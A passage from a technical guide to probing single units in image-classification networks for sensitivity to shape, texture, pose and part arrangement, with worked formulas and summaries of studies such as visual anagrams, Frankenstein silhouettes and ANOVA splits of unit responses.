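| Sum before the ReLU | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Activation after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

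The activation stays at zero until halfway through the series and then climbs. This bend comes entirely from the ReLU, since the sum fed into it has no break. Testers should plot the sum as well, because the activation alone can make it look as if the unit groups the first five images together.

Class probabilities exaggerate small changes even more. When only two classes are in contention, the probability of one is

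p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is its score minus the other's. If d rises evenly from −8 to +8 over nine images, p is 0.12 for the fourth image, 0.50 for the fifth and 0.88 for the sixth. Two of the eight steps account for three quarters of the change.

The pictures may not change evenly either. As a dog's outline thickens, the gap between its legs narrows gradually and then closes, which removes a long stretch of contour at once. Counting the pixels that change at each step will reveal some of these jumps, but Lieber's results suggest that a simple measure can miss changes that affect a neuron's response.

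A sum that stays nearly level on both sides of a jump would be better evidence for a category boundary. The jump should come at a similar point for many pairs of dogs and cats, and no similar jump should appear when one dog is morphed into another in equally large steps.

A flat line at a high response means that the unit tolerates the change. A flat line at zero is harder to interpret, because the unit may be insensitive to the change or its summed input may be varying while staying below the ReLU's threshold. A hump in the middle means that the unit responds more strongly to an intermediate shape than to either endpoint.

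### Setting a unit's activation and drawing the result

In *Linking in Style* (2024), Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube changed a unit's activation and had a generator draw a picture to match, the reverse of the usual test, which changes a picture and records the unit's activation. They did this for all 2,048 units in the last layer before ResNet-50's class scores.

Their generator, StyleGAN-XL, can generate images of every ImageNet class. For each class they studied, the researchers generated 5,000 images, ran them through ResNet-50 and fitted a linear model that predicts an image's latent code from its activations. To study a unit, they took one image's activations and changed that unit's value in steps, from the lowest they had observed to the highest. At each step, the linear model converted the altered activations into a latent code, and StyleGAN-XL generated an image from it. For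 one unit, the caps of several kinds of fungi changed size as the unit's value changed.

Looking through thousands of series by eye would be slow and subjective, so software marked up to nine parts in each picture, such as the ears and legs. It measured each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. The researchers then scored how concentrated the changes were:

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√k − 1).

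Here x lists the changes in k measurements, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With nine parts, a unit that changes only the area of the ears scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1. One that changes two parts equally scores (3 − 1.41)/2 ≈ 0.79, and one that changes all nine equally scores 0. A few of the units tested on dog pictures had very high scores, including some that mainly changed the legs or the ears. Others changed the snout, ears and head together.

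The team also adjusted whole lists of activations to turn a picture of one breed into another. The pictures on either side of the point where the predicted class changed looked the same to the human eye, yet the probability jumped. This can happen without any jump in what the network computes, because of the formula for p. Between a pug and a chihuahua, the ears grew steadily through the class change, while brightness levelled off after it.

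Changing only one unit's value may create a list that no real picture would produce, a problem ordinary morphs don't have. The formula still returns a code for such a list, so the tester should run the drawn pictures back through the network and check that the unit's activation rises along the series. Wehrheim and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only generated pictures, which lack the full variety of photographs, and that the method doesn't yet work for vision transformers.

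### Turning the object

Rotating an object in the plane of the picture keeps the shape of its outline but changes the direction of every edge. A curve detector can stop responding after a turn of about 45 degrees, even though the curve is still there. Rotating the object in depth, so that a side-on dog comes to face the camera, changes the outline itself. A unit that depends on the side-on outline should stop responding, while a unit that detects fur should keep most of its response.

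The outline doesn't change at a constant rate. If a dog is 200 pixels long and 60 wide, and we treat it as a box seen from far away, its width in the picture after a turn of θ degrees is

200 cos θ + 60 sin θ.

This gives 200 pixels at the start, 203 at 30 degrees, 152 at 60 and 60 at 90. The response of a unit tuned to the outline could therefore stay steady for the first 30 degrees and then drop quickly, even without a category boundary. The visible area of fur also shrinks, which lowers a fur unit's average activation, so the tester should record the maximum as well.

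Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how rotation affects object recognition by whole networks. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, correctly classified 83% of the pictures when the objects stood upright at a normal distance. Its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09% when they were in random poses.

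That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the objects also varied in position and distance, and the correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. A second experiment separated these factors. The researchers started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one thing at a time. The table gives medians across the objects:

| What changed | Share misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
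|---|---|---|
| Turn to left or right | 69% | 10.3° |
| Tip forwards or backwards | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll sideways | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% in size |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

An overturned school bus is still yellow and has the same surface pattern, so the failures suggest that the network needed more than colour and pattern to name the objects. They don't prove that it needed the outline, because rotation also squeezes the visible texture and exposes other surfaces, such as the underside of the bus.

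Training on unusual poses helped only with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on such poses of their 30 objects, and its error rate on unusual poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects, the error rate was still 89.2%.

Later networks do much better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report that a large version of EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. They used that network to pick easy and hard views of 51 objects, then gave people and other models a choice of two names for each picture. The best of five pure vision networks was right on 70.1% of the rotated objects, against 50% for guessing. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model that Google has since replaced, scored 97.7%.

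The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated views because EfficientNet had failed on them, which biased the test against similar networks. Even on the views that EfficientNet had recognised, the best network reached 82%, well below people's accuracy. When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards the networks', but they made different mistakes.

### Units that tolerate a turn

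These studies scored answers, but Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, also recorded the activity of units. They trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, for instance 50 models of airplane. The training images showed some objects from every direction and the rest from only a narrow range.

The networks recognised the objects with restricted views best at orientations close to the familiar ones and when the objects were rotated within the picture. In special cases, they also recognised a new view whose silhouette matched a familiar one, such as an airplane from behind after training on its front. Performance on rotations within the picture improved as the networks were trained on more of the other objects from all sides. Convolutional networks and a vision transformer gave similar results.

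To measure a unit's tolerance, the researchers compared its average activations a and b for two sets of orientations:

δ = 1 − |a − b|/(a + b).

Activations of 6 and 4 give a score of 0.8, and activations of 6 and 0 give 0. Because activations of 0.06 and 0.04 also give 0.8, Cooper and colleagues counted only cases in which both averages were in the top 5% of all activations. Units scored higher for the orientations that the networks handled well, and networks with higher scores were more accurate on the objects with restricted views. Based on correlational evidence, Cooper and colleagues propose that units learn to tolerate rotation from the fully seen objects and apply this tolerance to others with similar features.

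A high δ doesn't show which feature a unit responds to. A unit that responds to an airplane's grey paint would score well at every angle, so the tester has to repeat the rotation with a different surface on the airplane.

Results for one object may not carry over to another, either. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, rendered 20 objects from 50 viewpoints. They could estimate an object's viewpoint from the activations of most of the network layers they tested if they had fitted their method to other views of that object. When they left an object out of the fitting, their estimates for it were no better than chance. A tester should therefore rotate several dogs, and several other animals, before describing how a unit responds to pose.

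### Units tuned to solid shape

A unit may respond to form without responding much to an outline. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) compared solid-looking objects with flat shapes that had exactly the same contour. They used a kind of guided morphing to find good stimuli for each V4 neuron. They started with random branching forms, and over several generations a program made altered copies of those that drew the strongest responses. They showed some of the best forms in four versions: matte solid, polished solid, bright flat and dark flat.

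They scored each neuron as

SP = (S − F)/max(S, F),

where S and F are its total responses to the better solid version and the better flat version. Totals of 10 and 4 give 0.6, and reversing them gives −0.6. Of 143 neurons, 94 scored above zero. Many responded to a particular piece of solid form, such as a limb tilted in a certain direction.

Shading adds brightness changes inside the outline, so these neurons might have preferred the solid versions only because of those changes. Several controls make this unlikely for V4. When the researchers varied the contrast, 11 neurons with a clear solid preference still had an average score of 0.26. The average was 0.21 for 11 neurons tested with random-dot pictures, in which only the difference between the two eyes' views reveals the shape. When both forms looked like glass or chrome, 20 of 25 neurons still responded more to a preferred form than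 to a poor one.

Units in AlexNet's third layer had a similar spread of scores. The average for 376 units was 0.15, and a unit with that score responds to the flat version 85% as strongly as to the solid one. Some units preferred the solid version much more strongly, including one that responded almost exclusively to thick solid limbs with sharp ends and so would barely respond to a silhouette.

The case for true solid-shape tuning is weaker in AlexNet than in V4, because the random-dot test can't be run on a network that takes a single image as input. AlexNet's units might respond to smooth changes in brightness regardless of the form that produces them. To check this, a tester could keep the outline and move the shading around inside it, so that the shading no longer fits a solid object. A unit that responds to solid form should then lose much of its activation, while one that responds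 to gradual shading should keep it. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning approaches* uses models of individual V4 neurons to examine how a preference for solid over flat relates to a preference for shape over texture in the same cell.

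## Telling overall form from local contour

A unit that responds as strongly to a dog with a brick texture as to one with fur may be responding to the dog's overall form, or only to a local contour such as the tip of one ear. To find out which, the tester has to rearrange the parts without changing them. The usual ways are to shuffle square pieces of a photograph, rearrange the parts of a silhouette, or build two different objects from the same pieces.

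### Shuffling the pieces of a photograph

The grid shuffling that Burgert and colleagues used to measure accuracy can also test a single unit. If the unit detects ear tips, its maximum response should stay about the same wherever the ear lands, as long as no cut runs through the ear, but if it depends on the whole dog, the maximum should fall. Comparing several grids shows how large an intact region is required. In a 224-pixel picture, a 3 × 3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide, and an 8 × 8 grid gives pieces of 28 pixels.

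Most units can't avoid the new edges where unrelated pieces meet. If the pieces are p pixels wide and the receptive field is r pixels wide, the share of positions at which the field lies inside one piece is

((p − r + 1)/p)².

When a photograph is cut into 75-pixel square pieces and shuffled, a 51-pixel receptive field fits inside a single piece at (25/75)², or 11%, of positions. At the other 89%, the field contains a border that was not in the photograph, so a drop in activation could come from these borders instead of the loss of the original arrangement.

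Burgert and colleagues measured this side effect on whole networks. They shuffled a picture, copied only the two-pixel-wide strips along the borders, and laid these strips over the original, unshuffled picture. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| Network | 4 × 4, borders only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, borders only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
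| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

They concluded that borders alone don't explain the effect of shuffling. This is clear for ConvNeXtV2 but less clear for the modern ResNet-50, where the borders alone caused a drop of 13 percentage points on the 4 × 4 grid, compared with 16 for the full shuffle. The strips also interrupt the object's real contours, so the control probably overestimates the harm from the borders.

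The same overlay works for a single unit. If the activation falls from 8 to 7 with the borders and to 2 with the full shuffle, the borders are not the main cause of the drop. As another control, a tester can fill each piece of a shuffled dog with that piece's average colour, which keeps the borders but removes the content, and check that the unit does not respond. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) describes a similar control for small patches pasted into pictures to change a network's answer. When the researchers shuffled the pixels inside a patch or replaced them with their average colour, a few insertions still changed the answer, which they attributed to edges and other artefacts.

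### Rearranging a silhouette

A silhouette has no inner detail, so cutting it adds fewer accidental edges than cutting an image that does. In an early example, Baker and colleagues scrambled silhouettes, and VGG-19 still recognised most of them. In *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, Jarvers and Neumann (2023) describe a tidier version that Nicholas Baker and James Elder published in 2022. Baker and Elder cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right, and lined up the edges again. These "Frankenstein" silhouettes keep nearly all of the contour but change how the top relates to the bottom. People recognised them less well than intact silhouettes, but the networks, which included vision transformers and a ResNet trained on stylised pictures, did equally well on both.

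In another version, Baker and Elder moved the two halves apart. People and networks both did worse, but each half now had a long straight edge, which could have caused the drop by itself. Flipping the lower half also reverses the direction of every contour in it, so a unit that responds to a paw pointing left would stop responding even if it ignored the rest of the dog. Showing the unit a mirror image of the whole silhouette would test for this sensitivity to direction.

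### Why studies of shape reach opposite answers

Jarvers and Neumann's review covers studies that found networks sensitive to shape and studies that found them largely insensitive to it. They argue that the studies were measuring different things, and sort the methods into four groups:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with some cues removed, such as silhouettes | Whether a network can use a cue | The pictures are unlike the training photographs |
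| Cue-conflict images | Which cue decides the answer | An ear and a whole outline both count as shape |
| Triplets of images | Whether shared shape makes activations more similar than shared colour or texture | An object's position and size also affect similarity |
| Analysis of whole layers | What information a layer carries | Later layers may not use it |

In a 2017 triplet study, Ritter and colleagues found that an Inception network gave more similar activations to objects with the same shape than to objects with the same colour. A network like this can still tend to classify cue-conflict images by texture, because it may carry information about shape but give it little weight in its answer.

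Jarvers and Neumann proposed two explanations for the conflicting results. Networks may use local shape but not overall form, or their middle layers may register shape that the last layers discard. To test both, they took 685 photographs of single objects and made three versions of each: a silhouette, a Frankenstein silhouette, and a silhouette with random noise in a five-pixel band along its edge. The noise damages local contour but leaves the overall form. They then checked whether eight networks named each version more accurately than chance:

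| Network | Silhouette | Frankenstein | Noisy edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 (receptive fields of 17 pixels) | no | no | no |
| AlexNet and VGG-19 | yes | yes | no |
| GoogLeNet, two ResNet-50s, CORnet-S and a vision transformer | yes | yes | yes |

AlexNet and VGG-19 are plain feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. Their results are consistent with using only local contour. In a ResNet, residual connections add a block's input to its output. CORnet-S also reuses the same weights several times, which makes it equivalent to a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps. GoogLeNet has neither feature, but it processes each input with filters of several sizes in parallel.

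The researchers also compared activations layer by layer. They listed how different the activations were for every pair of photographs, made the same list for the silhouettes, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means that when two objects' photographs produce similar activations, their silhouettes do too. In the ResNets and CORnet-S, all three kinds of silhouette correlated with the photographs above chance after the third block. Some of these correlations disappeared in the fourth block and returned in the final layer. In AlexNet and VGG-19, most layers showed no such correlation. The transformer's results fitted neither explanation well.

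Jarvers and Neumann suggest that residual and recurrent connections let a network compare each place in the image with its surroundings, a simple form of grouping. The evidence for this is weak. A network that depended on overall form should have done worse on the Frankenstein silhouettes than on intact ones, but these networks showed no consistent difference. The researchers acknowledge that the networks could tolerate a noisy edge by using contours somewhat longer than the noise, but reply that CORnet-S tolerated the noise even though it has fewer layers than VGG-19 and its filters cover less of the image. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the connections.

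*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports a related failure in a much larger test of more than 1,000 models. Most could no longer categorise objects once the researchers broke the contours into fragments, which people join up without effort.

### Scrambling features instead of pixels

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) rearranged an image's features without creating borders by scrambling a network's activations instead of the picture. They first trained a base network whose receptive fields were 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, then froze its weights and trained a second network on its final activation maps. Each position in these maps holds a list of activations describing one region of the picture, so moving the lists changes the arrangement of features without damaging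 any of them.

The team used 75,471 hand-drawn sketches, 37,322 animal photographs, and ImageNet. Adding the second network improved accuracy most for sketches and small receptive fields. Two comparisons suggest that the improvement came from using the arrangement:

- **No combining across positions.** When the second network could process each position only separately, accuracy rose only slightly, so the extra layers were not the main reason for the gain.
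- **A fixed scramble during training.** When the team moved the lists to the same wrong places for every picture, the second network improved accuracy less for sketches and not at all for the photographs.

They also took second networks trained on the correct arrangement and scrambled the features only during testing. Accuracy fell sharply for sketches but only slightly for animal photographs. Swapping features only between neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so the drop was not due to scrambling as such.

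Within ImageNet, the effect varied widely by class. With 11-pixel fields, some classes kept 91% of their score after scrambling and others only 5%. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most. The tester's choice of object class may therefore affect whether a unit appears to depend on arrangement.

Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can learn spatial arrangement only up to an intermediate size. Even for sketches, widening the base fields beyond 47 pixels, which cover about 4% of the picture's area, added little. When the team repeatedly cropped pictures to find the smallest part that a network recognised, the network with the widest fields often needed only a small detail, such as a zebra's face.

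This is compatible with Jarvers and Neumann's results. A Frankenstein silhouette leaves a dog's head intact, so a network that has learned how the ears, eyes and muzzle fit together can still recognise it without using the form of the whole dog. The Frankfurt team also trained networks on sketches, which have no texture to rely on, to find out what a network can learn, whereas Jarvers and Neumann tested what particular networks had already learned from photographs. Neither study found good evidence that convolutional networks use the overall form of an object.

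### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Shuffled dogs and Frankenstein silhouettes are no longer normal objects, so a weak response may only mean that the picture looks strange. Flipping half of a silhouette also leaves a symmetric object unchanged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

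They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the program estimates the noise twice. It gets the first estimate, ε₁, from the current picture and a description of a wolf. It then rearranges the picture's pieces and gets the second, ε₂, with a description of an elephant. Finally, it moves the parts of the second estimate back to the original order and adds the two:

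ε = ε₁ + Π⁻¹(ε₂),

where Π⁻¹ reverses the rearrangement. Removing this combined noise makes the picture a little more like a wolf in one order and a little more like an elephant in the other. The descriptions asked for black paint on a grey background, which keeps colour and texture similar across the pieces.

The first set has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. A model guessing at random among the nine would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. Requiring both answers matters because a model that attends only to the pieces would give the same answer for both pictures and get at most one right. A model that is right on 60% of the pictures could score from 20% to 60%, depending on how its correct answers are distributed across the pairs.

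The 86 trained models varied widely. These are some of the scores:

| Model | CSS |
|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captioned images | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained with captioned images | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| BagNet-9 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 1.4% |

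The best models came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models, since SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained with labels both classify about 75% of the photographs correctly. Doshi and colleagues credit methods that train a model to match part of an image with the whole image or its caption. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data.

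The way a transformer encodes position also seems to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a fixed label for each place in the image. Scores ranged from 39% to 53% for versions that instead encode the distance between patches.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the models' scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the first set. They also considered whether a model could succeed through "border-hacking", by recognising small features where two pieces meet. The BagNets scored near chance, although they can process patches that cross a border, up to 33 pixels wide. This rules out very small border features as an explanation for high scores, but not larger ones, such as a wolf's ear formed from two pieces. A high CSS therefore shows that a model is sensitive to how the pieces fit together, but not necessarily across the whole animal.

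Shape bias and CSS correlate at 0.64 across the models, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all raised shape bias considerably but raised CSS little or not at all.

CSS also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. It had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and a correlation of 0.76 with reliance on the object rather than its background, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. These correlations don't show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other abilities, because a generally better model could do well on all of these tests.

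### Where a transformer assembles the form

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can cut off part of that exchange and see what fails. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one transformer block at a time, they restricted each patch's attention either to patches within one or two steps or to patches farther away. The class token, which the model uses for its answer, could still attend to everything. They measured how much the class token and the CSS changed.

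Letting patches attend only to their neighbours did the most damage in the middle blocks and much less in the early and late ones. Blocking attention to neighbours but not to distant patches made little or no difference. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a much lower CSS, depended less on distant patches.

The comparison is uneven, though, because a patch in the middle of the grid has only 13 patches within two steps, including itself. One condition therefore removes 243 of the 256 patches and the other removes 13. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches scattered across the picture would be a fairer control. "Distant" also means anything more than two patches away, and one piece of the anagram is about four patches wide, so two patches in the same piece can count as distant. The experiment is better evidence for which blocks matter than for the distance over which patches must share information.

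A single block can have little effect in a deep model, so the researchers also restricted attention in all the blocks before or after a chosen point. Across four sizes of DINOv2, the middle blocks again contributed most to the final class token, and the later blocks could not make up for the loss.

Comparing activations gave a similar result without any blocking. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar activations, even when they showed different animals. Just past the middle of the network, activations for pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar activations throughout the network.

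In the conference abstract *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism. They split each patch's activations into a part that encodes position and a part that encodes content. In models with a high CSS, the positional part kept its geometry into the deeper layers, while the content part changed to reflect distant parts of the image. When they removed the influence of those distant parts from the middle blocks, the CSS collapsed. On this account, the activations for a patch of black paint come to represent part of a wolf's leg while still encoding where the leg is. *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez) describes a similar process for parts of faces.

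*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), which covers 25 models, also points to the middle layers. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a patch's activations whether the patch belonged to the object or the background. Classifiers trained on the middle layers typically did best. For many models, the classifiers still worked after the researchers replaced every texture at random, and they tended to pick out regions that were surrounded or bulged outwards. But separating an object from its background requires less information than representing how its parts fit together.

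### Testing one unit with anagram pairs

To test a single unit, the tester needs at least two sets of pieces, each of which can form both animals. Different units would give different patterns of activation:

| Kind of unit | Wolf, set 1 | Elephant, set 1 | Wolf, set 2 | Elephant, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a wolf's overall form | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Responds to a contour inside one piece of set 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
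| Responds to black paint | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Responds to a curve that happens to form at a border in the first wolf | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unit that is sensitive to arrangement activates strongly for one animal and weakly for the other, whichever pieces they are made from. The bottom row shows why a single pair isn't enough, so the tester should use dozens of sets, with the pieces cut in different places relative to the animal. The pieces should change places without rotating, because a unit that prefers one orientation might not respond to a rotated piece.

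Even the pattern in the top row could come from a unit that responds to wolf ears, if every wolf's ears form where pieces meet. To check, the tester can cut the ear out of the whole wolf and show it alone on the same grey background. If the unit still gives 8, the ear is enough. If it gives 1 for the ear and for every other part shown alone, but 8 for the whole wolf, it needs several parts together. Shuffling those parts then shows whether their positions also matter.

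Some units can't respond to the overall form of an animal that fills the picture because their receptive fields are too small. The anagrams are 256 pixels wide, and each piece is 64 pixels wide. A 51-pixel field can overlap at most four pieces at once. Where the field lies inside one piece, the unit's activation is the same in both pictures after accounting for the piece's move. Any difference between its responses to the wolf and the elephant must therefore come from the borders between pieces. These units are a useful control because they show how much the borders alone can change an activation. A wide field makes sensitivity to overall form possible but doesn't guarantee it.

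This shortcut doesn't work for vision transformers, because their attention spans the whole picture. Instead, the tester can let patches attend only to their neighbours in the blocks before the unit, then repeat the test. If the unit's responses change from 8 for wolves and 1 for elephants to 4 for both, the original difference depended on information from farther away.

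## Scoring one unit on a grid of shapes and textures

To find out whether a texture that matters on a dog matters as much on a car, the tester can show the unit every shape with every texture. A texture swap isn't enough because it varies the texture on only one shape, and neither is an outline series, which varies the shape but uses only one texture. With the full grid, the tester can calculate how much of the variation in the unit's activation comes from shape, from texture and from particular combinations of the two. The result depends partly on how the tester records the activation.

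### Which number to record

It is useful to record the sum before the ReLU as well as the activation, because the most negative sums can show what suppresses the unit. In *curve detectors*, the 2020 study of InceptionV1, photographs that brought the main unit's sum close to zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs. The most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle. In AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues found a fifth-layer unit that responded most to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads and was suppressed most by human faces below the eyebrows. However, later layers receive only the activation after the ReLU, so the activation better indicates what the rest of the network can use.

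The version of the network also matters. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton compared a PyTorch version of the network with the TensorFlow original. Small differences in one normalisation step, introduced during conversion, significantly changed the network's behaviour.

Units also differ in scale, so an activation of 9 means little by itself. A common yardstick is the unit's own spread over ordinary photographs:

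z = (activation − average over photographs)/(SD over photographs),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. The drawn curves that reached 24 standard deviations were measured on this scale. A z of 3 is less unusual than it sounds, though. On a bell curve, only about 0.13% of values are that high, but the main curve detector's positive activations follow an exponential curve, on which the figure is about 1.8%. It therefore helps to report what share of photographs activate the unit more strongly than the test picture does.

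### Structure in the strong activations, texture in the weak ones

A channel produces many activations for one picture, and the strong ones may carry different information from the weak ones. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only the strongest activations, by absolute value, in each channel's map and set the rest to zero. To see what the strong and weak activations carried, they built new pictures whose Gram matrices in VGG-16 matched those of a photograph. The new pictures kept recognisable structure when all the activations were used, but lost much of it and showed mostly texture when the strongest were left out.

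The same operation also raised shape bias on cue-conflict images. With only the top 10% or 20% of activations kept and no further training, AlexNet and VGG-16 reached about the shape bias of the leading vision transformers of the time, or exceeded it. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with a layer that kept the top 20% of activations. Its accuracy on stylised pictures was 55.4%, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On another ten classes, the figures were 59.7% and 52.4%.

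"Structure" here may mean only the parts of objects. Doshi and colleagues found that keeping the strongest activations did little to improve a network's sensitivity to how parts fit together. Sharp edges also tend to produce large activations, so contrast may explain some of the effect.

The result means that, for a single unit, the choice between the maximum and the average can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a unit's map has 169 positions, and a furry dog produces an activation of 10 at the tip of the ear, 1 at each of 40 positions on the fur, and 0 elsewhere. Replacing the fur with metal removes the 40 weak activations. The maximum stays at 10, so the unit appears not to need fur. The average falls by 80%, from 50/169 to 10/169, so the unit appears to depend heavily on fur. A tester who ignores activations below 5 will see no change in either measure and won't notice the disagreement.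 It is best to choose one measure beforehand and report the other beside it.

### Splitting the variation into three shares

Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* that one number per picture is hard to interpret because several properties of an image usually affect the same neuron, so a change in its response doesn't show which property changed. A full grid of shapes and textures doesn't remove this ambiguity from any single response, but it lets the tester measure how much each property contributes across all the responses.

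Take a grid of a shapes and b textures, made by one of the methods for changing texture while keeping shape. Let rᵢⱼ be the activation for shape i with texture j. Rᵢ is the average for shape i across all textures, Cⱼ is the average for texture j across all shapes, and M is the average of the whole grid. The variation then splits as follows:

total = Σᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ − M)²

shape = b · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − M)²

texture = a · Σⱼ (Cⱼ − M)²

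interaction = Σᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ − Rᵢ − Cⱼ + M)²

A two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the total variation in the unit's responses into shape, texture and interaction. The interaction is the variation left unexplained when the average effect of the shape is added to the average effect of the texture. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that sum to 100%.

The activations in the next two grids are invented. In grid A, the unit responds most to dogs and also somewhat to fur:

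| Grid A | Fur | Metal | Ceramic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Car | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Teapot | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The shape term is 3 × (3² + 2² + 1²) = 42, and the texture term is 3 × (2² + 1² + 1²) = 18. The total is 60, so shape accounts for 70%, texture for 30% and interaction for 0%. Fur adds 3 to the activation whichever object it covers, so a texture swap would change the activation by the same amount on the car as on the dog.

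In grid B, the unit responds only to the furry dog:

| Grid B | Fur | Metal | Ceramic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here the shape and texture terms each equal 3 × (2² + 1² + 1²) = 18, and the total is 72. Shape and texture each account for 25% of the total, and the interaction accounts for 50%.

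The unit in grid B needs the dog shape and the fur together, so a tester who swaps only one property can measure correctly and still misread the unit. Swapping only the dog's texture gives the top row, where the activation falls from 9 to 0 and the unit looks texture-driven. Keeping the fur and swapping only the shape gives the first column, where the same fall makes the unit look shape-driven. A tester who starts with a metal car sees only zeros, whichever property they swap.

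The shares don't show how much the pictures changed the unit's activation. The standard deviation of the nine activations in grid A is √(60/9), or about 2.6. If the unit's standard deviation over ordinary photographs is 3, the grid covers a good part of its normal range. If it is 40, the activation varies very little across the grid by comparison, and shape explains 70% of that small variation.

### Where an interaction comes from

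A unit that simply adds its evidence for dog shape and fur could produce grid B without detecting a special conjunction of the two. Suppose its sums before the ReLU are 9, 0 and 0 for the dog, and 0, −9 and −9 for both the car and the teapot. The dog shape adds 9 with any texture, and fur adds 9 on any shape, so these sums split into 50% shape, 50% texture and no interaction. The ReLU then turns every negative sum into zero, which gives grid B exactly, so the interaction comes entirely from the ReLU. To the next layer, the unit still behaves like a detector of furry dogs, so the splits before and after the ReLU are both worth reporting.

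An interaction also appears when a unit's response is a shape factor multiplied by a texture factor. The prediction for each cell is then Rᵢ × Cⱼ/M. In grid B, this gives 3 × 3/1 = 9 for the furry dog and zero for every other cell, which matches the grid exactly. Texture scales such a unit's response, in this case down to zero, but never changes which shape it prefers. When the interaction is large, it helps to look at the grid itself, because the share alone can't distinguish scaling from a reversal of preference, such as a unit that prefers dogs in fur but cars in metal.

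### From shape neurons to texture neurons in V4

In *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*, Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019) ran this kind of experiment on 101 neurons in two monkeys. They showed the monkeys 225 plain shapes, made by rotating 30 basic ones, and 168 texture patches, made from 21 textures at four rotations and two sizes. All the images had the same average brightness, except for two extra versions of a circle.

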